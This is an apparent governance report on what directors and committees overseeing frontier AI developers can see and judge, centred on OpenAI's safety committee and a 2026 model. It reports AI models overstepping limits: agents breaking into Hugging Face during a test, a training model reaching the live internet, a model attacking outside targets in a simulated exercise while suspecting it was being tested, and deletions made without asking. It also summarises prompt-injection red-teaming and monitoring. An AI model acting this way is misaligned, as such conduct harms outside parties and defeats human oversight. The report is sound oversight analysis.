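# Technical access and expert capacity of corporate overseers to assess frontier AI models

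## Who oversees a frontier AI developer, and what evidence a new model produces

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. This report uses "overseers" to mean the directors, board committees, trustees, observers and advisers who supervise a company's managers but don't run the company themselves. In most companies, the hardest questions overseers face concern money and law. At a frontier developer, they may also have to judge whether a new model is safe to train further, use inside the company or release to the public.

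Suppose a board committee must decide next week whether to release a model. Management has given it a summary, some test scores, a description of the safeguards and a recommendation. The underlying evidence includes thousands of transcripts, several reports from outside testers, and the model itself. How much of that evidence can the members get access to, and how much of it could they understand?

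### Overseers, managers, safety groups and regulators

A director sits on the company's board, votes there and owes legal duties to the company. The board can usually replace the chief executive, which gives executives a reason to answer its questions. A board committee is a small group of directors that the board assigns to one subject and gives whatever powers it chooses. The board can change those powers without renaming the committee. When OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024, the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) named the chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the four directors leading it. Nine months later, OpenAI (2025) described the committee as having authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

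A trustee here is a member of a body outside the board that has some power over it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of its directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also had a formal duty to brief the trust regularly. An observer attends board meetings and normally receives the board papers, but has no vote. An advisory member has no vote and usually no right to the papers. The company asks for the member's opinion and may ignore it. OpenAI mentions one advisory body, its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

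Management makes the decisions, with advice from an internal safety group. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision on whether to go ahead and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. Its members may well know more about a model's dangers than anyone on the board, but the company's leadership appoints them for one year at a time and can decide without them. An overseer's seat should not depend on the executive under review, which is why Altman's place on the first SSC was awkward.

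A regulator is a public authority that gets its power from law and is outside the company. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the company must report some incidents to the authorities. The regulator does not take part in the company's release decisions. The European rules add another set of overseers, the directors of the subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee the same kinds of risk for EU purposes.

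### From training run to system card

The evidence a developer collects depends first on its safety framework, the published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a "High" threshold, at which OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before release, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it also needs them during development. This version dates from April 2025, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another.

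GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, was the first model the company rated Critical. It is a good example, though nearly all of the account comes from OpenAI.

While a large model trains, the developer saves copies of it, called checkpoints, which testers can work on long before training ends. OpenAI has committed to picking a checkpoint during development and applying the framework to it if it expects a severe risk to arise before release. Because training continues after such a test, a committee member who reads the result should ask which checkpoint produced it and how much the model has changed since.

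A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one in advance, which is the score at which the model may have reached a dangerous level. If OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation.

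The cyber tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) show that a single score may be limited evidence of what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test. In assessments led by human experts, it also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

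After a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out a Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), confirmed the level on September 1, and released the model two days later. A committee that met once a quarter might not have met at all between the first finding and the release.

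Every such score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools and extra training to bring out a model's full ability. OpenAI tests at the highest settings, with the best supporting software, and with a version of the model that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may yet find a better method. A low score is therefore harder to interpret than a high one, because either the model is weak or the testers did not try hard enough. To tell which, a reader needs the raw results, meaning the transcripts, logs, scores per run and test settings that staff summarize. The SAG receives a Capabilities Report, which compiles the results with any observations that affect their interpretation.

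Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. OpenAI distinguishes it from expert probing, in which, for example, biologists try their own scenarios on a model that refuses nothing and then rate how much it helped. When given prompts written to get around refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%. Gray Swan, a company that builds such attacks, ran 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads while it works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an estimated 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 tries, down from 27.0% for the older model. The chance on a single try is lower. Staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, which also covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk and the limits of the information.

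Internal use produces a different kind of evidence. OpenAI made Astra widely available to its employees as a coding agent only after an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model keeps to its instructions and limits) and a period of restricted use. It also replayed 54,218 of its employees' earlier coding tasks with Astra doing the last step. Its monitor flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a live monitoring system that covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward), all evaluations and internal use of the coding agent. The system alerts a person when something looks wrong.

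Outside evaluators test the model with their own methods. OpenAI has given them early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning, though it also reviews and approves what they publish. Their findings on Astra differed from OpenAI's. In an OpenAI test, a model stuck on a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking a system outside the task, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, placed Astra in a simulated hacking exercise that seemed to have an open internet connection. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation, which weakens the finding by an unknown amount. Even so, an overseer who saw only one of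 these results would view the model differently from one who saw both.

The SAG weighs the two internal reports and any outside opinions, then recommends release, further testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive makes the decision. At launch, the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards. The card is the easiest evidence to obtain and the last to appear. It can also contain mistakes. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health tests that it had misconfigured.

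Overseers usually become involved near the end of this sequence. OpenAI's framework gives the SSC "visibility into processes" and lets it review decisions and require reports, and the board can reverse management's decisions. But the Capabilities Report goes to the SAG, and the framework lists no report that the committee receives automatically. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's board and trust must approve the company's risk report in one case, when the decision to proceed depends partly on how much risk the model adds to what already exists. Overseers may also become involved after a release. DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024) repeats a claim, qualified with "apparently", that OpenAI's earlier board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

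### Decisions before release

Late entry matters more because a model can do harm before the public has it. Two incidents in 2026 had nothing to do with a release decision. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a model still in training used a faulty network setting to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

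OpenAI plans for two routes to severe cyber harm. Malicious people may use the model, or the model may act without authorisation, which it can do as easily inside the company as outside. At the High level for cyber attack, the framework calls for safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

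Someone has to decide when those conditions are met. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted a large run on August 28, six days before Astra's release. A committee that considered only the release would have had no say in the pause or the restart. By November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI set out its safeguards separately for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

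### Access, expertise and capacity

To use this evidence, overseers need access, expertise and capacity. Access means they can get the reports, the raw results and the model, and can talk to the staff who ran the tests. Expertise means they can interpret the evidence. Capacity means they have enough time and help to do so before the decision is due. Overseers can have any two of these without the third.

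Even specialists can lack access. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose work is testing AI systems, would join it as embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within a developer under agreed terms. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the arrangement to deepen.

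A director with all of Astra's biology results and enough time to read them could still misinterpret them without expertise. On a test of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the threshold of 80%. The director would be wrong to conclude that the model fell short, because Astra refused many of the questions or answered them only in part. A refusal does not show that the model lacks the answer, and someone who gets past the refusal may obtain it. OpenAI therefore also calculates a cautious upper bound by counting each refusal and partial answer as a success, which raises Astra's score to 90%. An expert would also ask whether the test still distinguishes between models, since earlier models scored much the same and OpenAI is thinking of retiring it.

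UK AISI ran short of capacity even though it has specialist staff and had Astra to test before release. In its work on how well people can monitor the model, it could not complete the tests in which Astra carries out long tasks with tools, and it warned that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

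## Establishing what an overseer has a right to see

An overseer who asks for the transcripts behind a test score will often get them because management is willing to help. If management refuses, access depends on the overseer's position. A director's right to information comes from state law. A trustee or observer has whatever rights a contract grants, and an advisory member usually gets only what the company chooses to share.

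### A director's right to inspect

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs what their directors can demand. Section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law lets a director inspect the company's books and records if the reason relates to their work on the board. *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?* (Manwaring, 2016) explains that such a director has "virtually unfettered" access, at least equal to that of other board members. Judging whether a model is safe to release is part of a director's job, so the requirement of a board-related reason should rarely prevent an inspection.

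If the company refuses, the director can sue in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for business disputes. The company then has to prove that the director's purpose is improper, whereas a stockholder who wants the same papers has to prove a proper purpose. Lawsuits are rare because directors' rights are so broad, according to Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information*, a law firm's note on the 2016 case *Chammas v. NavLink*. They are also slow. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after first concluding that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and a director who sued on the first day might still have been waiting for a ruling at the release. The right is most useful as backing for a request, since management knows it would probably lose in court.

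*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Court of Chancery decision, described three exceptions. A company can withhold legally privileged material from a director if the director agreed to this beforehand, if the board openly set up a special committee without the director, or if the director and the company had clearly become adversaries. Ordinary test results are not privileged, but an investigation that lawyers run after an incident may be, and a director who has fallen out with management could have trouble getting access to it.

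Whether a director may inspect a company's records and whether he or she may share them are separate questions. In *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs*, the company conceded that a director could inspect its records, but the parties disputed, among other things, whether the court could forbid him to disclose them to a stockholder that owned half the company (FindLaw, *Kortum v. Webasto Sunroofs Inc*). A director elected by a trust should therefore settle in advance what he or she may tell the trustees.

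In March 2025, Delaware narrowed stockholders' rights to inspect company records. Goodwin (2025) explains that a court can now generally order a company to hand over only a fixed list of formal records, such as annual financial statements and the minutes of stockholder meetings. A stockholder can get more only by showing a "compelling need", or if the company lacks some of the listed records. The change probably doesn't affect directors' inspection rights, because the bill's synopsis, quoted by the legal blog Delaware Litigation, describes the new list as the materials "that a stockholder may demand to inspect". The blog's writer, who used to draft Delaware legislation, warns that these synopses are not always precise.

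California's rule for directors is broader. Its Corporations Code gives them an absolute right to inspect all records and physical property of the company and its subsidiaries. The rule covers companies incorporated in other states that have their main office in California, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Delaware's courts may not accept it, however. In *Juul Labs v. Grove* (2020), the Court of Chancery held that a stockholder in a Delaware company based in California could inspect its records only under Delaware law, and the same reasoning could apply to directors.

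OpenAI's structure creates another difficulty. The SSC's members are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. Section 220(d) covers the records of the corporation on whose board a director sits. But OpenAI makes a different entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for its models under California's frontier AI law. The Foundation can use its control to obtain the operating company's records, but a single Foundation director might not be able to. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware add some rights.

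### Logs, weights and a live model

No reported Delaware decision appears to address whether "books and records" include raw test results, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or a chance to use the model.

Directors have the best case for seeing the raw results. Section 224 of the same law lets a company keep its regular business records in any electronic form, provided it can turn them into "clearly legible paper form" within a reasonable time (Counsel Stack, *Del. Code tit. 8, § 224*, 2026). It must do so when anyone entitled to inspect the records asks (FindLaw, *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 224. Form of records*). The section covers how companies store records and does not define "books and records", but transcripts, logs and scores seem to fit that term comfortably. The courts have also looked beyond formal papers. In 2019, the Court of Chancery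 ordered Papa John's to give its founder, who was still a director, relevant emails and text messages.

Morris James concludes from *Chammas* that directors should ask for what they need rather than demand "all communications", which would include routine daily exchanges. For example, an OpenAI director could ask for the full records of the 34 cases that the company's monitor flagged in Astra's replayed coding tasks. A demand for everything the safety staff had written that month would be easier to refuse.

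Weights are harder to classify. They are data on the company's servers, like a digital ledger, but nobody could read them on paper, because a model with a trillion weights would fill a billion pages at a thousand numbers to a page. The company could argue that weights are its product and not a record of its business. It could also object on security grounds, since OpenAI's rules limit even indirect access to an unreleased model's weights to authorised personnel. A court can attach conditions to an inspection, which might meet that concern. Few directors would know what to do with the weights anyway. Directors are more likely to want to put questions to the model.

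The statute offers the least help to a director who wants to use a model, because inspection covers evidence that already exists, while using a model produces new evidence. The director could argue that the inspection right exists to serve the duties of the office. Morris James describes directors' inspection rights as "correlative" with their duties to stockholders, and a director may be unable to judge a model without trying it. That argument is reasonable but untested. It matters only to a director who cannot persuade the rest of the board, since a majority can tell management to provide access. A committee that wants to use models before release should therefore ask the board to write that access into the committee's charter before there is a disagreement about a particular model.

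### Trustees, observers and advisers

Section 220(d) covers only directors. A trustee's right to information depends on the documents that set up the trust and the trust's agreement with the company. Anthropic's trust, for instance, has a contractual right to certain information. If a company breaks such an agreement, the trust may be able to sue, but it has little to rely on for anything the agreement leaves out.

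An observer's rights usually come from an investment agreement. Under common venture capital terms, the company can withhold some board papers or ask the observer to leave the room to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, or to avoid a conflict of interest. The results of testing an unreleased model could easily count as trade secrets, so an observer could attend every board meeting without seeing the papers that matter most for safety.

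An adviser typically signs a confidentiality agreement, which limits what the adviser can reveal but need not require the company to show anything. If management provides a summary but declines to share the results behind it, the adviser can object or resign but usually has no legal claim.

### Why a director might settle for a summary

Even a director with a strong right to see the evidence may have little reason to exercise that right. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They are also protected when they rely in good faith on outside experts, provided the company chose the expert with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence. Without some rule like this, few people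 would agree to be directors, since nobody can personally check everything a large company does.

Suppose management concludes that a model's safeguards are good enough and gives a director a two-page summary. If she relies on the summary in good faith and it turns out to be wrong, section 141(e) protects her. If she asks for the transcripts and finds something worrying, she has to act on it. If she reads them and misses the problem, she has spent a week on them and is no better protected.

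The 2025 changes may make this worse. The records open to stockholders include materials the board received in connection with its decisions, so a stockholder can get transcripts more easily if they are in the board papers than if they stay with the safety staff. A cautious company lawyer might therefore prefer to keep the board papers short.

The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they could not rely on the talk as a defense, because it was not an informed report and they had asked too little about it. But the next year Delaware allowed companies to free directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. Shareholders of those companies can still sue directors for bad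 faith, which is much harder to prove.

Section 141(e) can also support a more demanding committee. If the committee takes care to hire a competent evaluator of its own, its members can rely on the evaluator's report as safely as on management's summary, though the summary is cheaper and arrives sooner.

### The duty to have a reporting system

Under a line of Delaware cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable board-level system for reporting major risks. They must then monitor it and respond to serious warnings, as Mondaq's *Corporate Governance Field Guide* explains. Directors can't claim to have relied on reports they never arranged to receive. A director who fails in these duties in bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty, and the company cannot waive damages for that.

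*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, which made ice cream and little else. In 2015, a listeria outbreak linked to its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold. A stockholder used section 220 to obtain company records and then sued the directors. According to his complaint, management had received repeated reports of contamination in the years before the deaths, but the board's minutes showed no sign that management had passed them on. The board had heard some favourable news about food safety. It had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring management to report on it.

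Blue Bell's directors pointed out that the company was subject to government inspections and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court found this insufficient because food safety was "mission critical" to an ice cream maker, and the alleged facts supported an inference that the board had made no good-faith effort to monitor it. The court let the case proceed but did not find the directors liable, since there had been no trial.

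The Boeing decision (2021) followed two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. No committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the board did not regularly discuss it. The board also had no reliable way to receive employees' safety complaints. Managers sometimes told the board about safety, but they decided when and how much. The Court of Chancery held that this was not a board-level reporting system. It also found that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem, when it should have asked whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing's directors settled the case for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with expertise in a field such as aviation safety.

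A frontier developer's board has a weakness similar to Boeing's if it receives safety information only when management chooses to send it. But the legal minimum is low. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. A board committee had received one briefing on cybersecurity and had reported nothing to the full board for about two years. The court considered this poor oversight but not bad faith, and noted that the stockholders had not identified a law the company had broken. A committee that gets even a thin management summary before each release would probably meet the standard.

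### Newer rules in California, Europe and Washington

Some AI safety failures are now also breaches of law, which could make claims like the one against SolarWinds easier to bring. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying out its safety processes and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law does not require a board committee or give any overseer a right to see test results.

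It does require that directors receive one kind of information. A large developer must have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on serious safety risks can report concerns. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. A quarterly report could easily arrive too late to inform a release decision. Still, it gives directors a source of bad news that does not depend on management's willingness to share it.

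The European Union's code of practice goes further on resources. In Commitment 8 of its safety and security chapter, developers that have signed the code commit to defining who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risks (roughly, risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The oversight role can go to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Signatories also commit to giving those responsible appropriate resources, including staff, money, "access to information and knowledge" and "computational resources". Because oversight is one of these responsibilities, an overseer can cite the commitment to argue for an analyst or computing time to run tests. But the developer first judges what is appropriate, and the code gives a director no personal right to sue.

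OpenAI's framework sets out no budget or staff for the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who have this role at the company. The company presents material changes to the framework to these directors and to the SSC. It may also obtain outside expert opinions, which the framework describes as helping the Safety Advisory Group. The overseers therefore learn when the rules change, but the framework does not commit the company to sending them each model's results.

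The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses boards more directly. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them. Each company will also designate "an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Staff who operate the controls will report to this committee, as will the internal team and the outside auditor that check their work. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

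This would have helped at Blue Bell or Boeing, where bad news had no regular path to the board. The auditor's report also gives the committee something to compare with management's account. But the commitment covers reports and does not mention raw results, use of the model, or money for the committee's own staff. It also does not specify who chooses and pays the auditor. There is no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two committees could receive very different reports.

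The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, as Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) argues that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign, so the promise may still acquire some legal weight.

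Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, said after its first meeting in October that it had set out a "protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in regulating AI. On November 2, Arnold & Porter still described the commitments as voluntary.

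### Rights by type of overseer

| Overseer | Source of right | What it reaches | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Section 220(d) | Existing records, probably including test logs; weights and use of the model are unsettled | Management at first, then the Court of Chancery decides |
| Member of a board committee | A director's rights, plus the committee's charter | Whatever the charter adds, which can include use of the model | The full board, which can change the charter |
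| Independent committee under the White House Accord | Voluntary commitment by the company | Reports from internal teams and external auditors | The company, with no formal enforcement |
| Body overseeing systemic risk under the EU code | Commitment 8, if the developer has signed | Appropriate information, staff, money and computing | The developer at first, subject to EU supervision |
| Trustee | Trust documents and agreement with the company | What those documents list | The company, for anything they leave out |
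| Observer | Usually an investment agreement | Board papers, often without privileged or secret material | The company, on the grounds in the agreement |
| Advisory member | Invitation or appointment letter | Usually what management offers | Management |

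## What OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives, and who helps it

Besides Delaware's inspection law, members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can rely on written commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI in October 2025. These cover the committee's powers, the information its chair receives and the help the company has to provide. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders could not tell whether anyone had warned the committee.

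### Members and place in the company

At first, five senior employees sat on the committee with Altman and three other directors. OpenAI listed the five as its chief scientist and its heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. These employees probably understood the test results better than any director, but the committee's first task was to evaluate processes that they ran.

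OpenAI made the committee more independent in September 2024. Its *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent committee of four directors, none of them employees. The chair was Zico Kolter, who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. However, Kolter was the only member whom OpenAI introduced as an AI specialist.

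The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists the Foundation's ten directors as of early September 2026. All of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

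This overlap lets D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman inspect the company's records as its directors, which Kolter cannot do. But it also means they have to review the decisions of a company they help govern. The Not For Private Gain coalition's earlier *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) argues that even conscientious directors would find it hard to keep the two roles apart.

### The agreements with California and Delaware

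The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities, which gave them a say when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation (PBC). They agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments made to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises a very similar list.

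Under these terms, the committee oversees the safety and security of model development and deployment. It can require additional safeguards, and it can halt a release even if the model is below the danger thresholds in OpenAI's framework. The Foundation and the company must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.

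When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. This rule doesn't remove every financial motive, because the Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this incentive could make the committee too willing to approve a release.

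The agreements give the committee a stronger role than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which leaves the final decision to the chief executive. OpenAI wrote the framework before the restructuring, and Not For Private Gain points out that the framework does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a deployment.

It is hard to tell how the two fit together because OpenAI has not published the approval contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. If managers wanted to restart a training run after a security failure, the committee could argue that it has to approve the restart because its authority covers development. The company could answer that this is a routine engineering decision, and outsiders would have no text they could use to settle the disagreement.

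Kolter is not a director of the company, but the agreements also give him some of the access a director would have. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives all the information that the board regularly gets, along with anything else it gets about safety and security. Most board observers are not guaranteed this much, but Kolter's right to information depends on what managers send to the company's board, so he has no right to hear about a problem they don't report to it.

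The provision on resources could be the most useful. The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission. These include access to OpenAI's models, advanced research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

Under this provision, the Foundation could require the company to provide a model, and perhaps two engineers to help test it. The memorandum does not specify whether this includes unreleased models, but access to "advanced research" would be of little use without them.

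The right belongs to the Foundation, not the committee, so Kolter would have to persuade the Foundation's board, almost all of whose members are also directors of the company that would bear the cost. The memorandum sets no budget or staffing level for the committee, but it lets the attorney general hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review changes such as a sale of control.

### How a finding reaches the committee

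OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers to ExploitBench. A doubt like this belongs in the Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to make its recommendation to the chief executive. Under the 2024 arrangements, the company's leadership then briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for each major release.

Testers, the advisory group and executives can each shorten the account before the committee is briefed. A doubt that took up a page in the Capabilities Report could become one line in the recommendation and be left out of the briefing, even if nobody meant to hide it. To see the original wording, the committee would have to ask for the Capabilities Report.

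In 2024, OpenAI also promised the committee regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, reports on monitoring after release, and regular contact with safety and security staff. The contact with staff is especially valuable because an employee can mention a problem that executives left out.

OpenAI gave one example of a review under these arrangements. Before OpenAI released o1 in 2024, the committee examined the model's safety evaluation results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether the model was ready. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement whether members saw transcripts or only scores.

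Contact with staff is useful only if the staff feel able to speak. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, sent the committee an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring with board members and senior executives. Some safety researchers can therefore reach directors outside the formal briefings, although the letter doesn't identify the board members. It gives only the researchers' side of the dispute.

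The three also addressed their letter to the Safety Advisory Group and a "Mission Advisory Council", and described all three bodies as having "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". The letter does not say who sits on the council, what it can decide or whether it sees test results. The council's name suggests that it gives advice, but doesn't show whether it is independent of management.

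### What the committee has done with its powers

The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that many other times its requests for information or more data before its final review had caused a delay. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

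The requests for data are more informative about access than the two formal delays. They suggest that management's initial evidence was sometimes incomplete, that members noticed, and that a model was held back while they got an answer. A committee with real influence would behave this way. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not identify the models, the missing data or how long the requests delayed them, so each delay could have been anything from an extra afternoon to a month of further testing. He also testified before the Hugging Face attack and before OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

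The committee's role in Astra's release is less clear. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models such as Astra. If so, its members either approved the release or chose not to stop it. The article doesn't report what evidence they examined or whether they asked for changes.

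The committee also had no finished standard to apply. The *Preparedness Framework* left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, which OpenAI intended to make before any model reached that level. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not made the update when it rated Astra Critical, and the coalition concluded that the company was improvising Astra's safeguards. OpenAI had at least announced some of them in August and paused work that did not meet its new security requirements. Still, the committee had to decide what would count as adequate protection while judging whether Astra had it.

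### Staff and expertise

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to helping it oversee the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March. The ones it announced worked on grants or general operations, including Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, who was to lead its grants for AI resilience. The coalition rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its promise to supply resources.

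That rating is cautious because the agreement that governs the company's support for the Foundation is not public, and company employees may be preparing analyses for the committee without any announcement. If they are, the committee has more time and expertise than it appears to have. But an analyst who depends on the company's managers for the next assignment may hesitate to tell the committee that those managers got something wrong. To get independent help, the committee would need analysts whom the Foundation hires and pays.

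The Foundation could easily afford salaries for a few evaluators. In March 2026, it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, and its stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the same trial that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain argues that this description ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company.

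Taylor's answer is weaker evidence than the coalition suggests, because he was asked about research and the committee doesn't need to do its own. But it does need people who can check the company's research, and nothing in his answer suggests that the Foundation employs any.

On September 9, 2026, six days after Astra's release, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human interests) from 2017 to 2021, and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments to train a model. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, and has worked on tests of frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. This experience makes him better able than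 most directors to recognise a weak evaluation.

According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Christiano will recuse himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. That is his title at CAISI, so the recusal seems to apply to his government work. If it applied to his work on the committee, he could take part in almost nothing the committee does.

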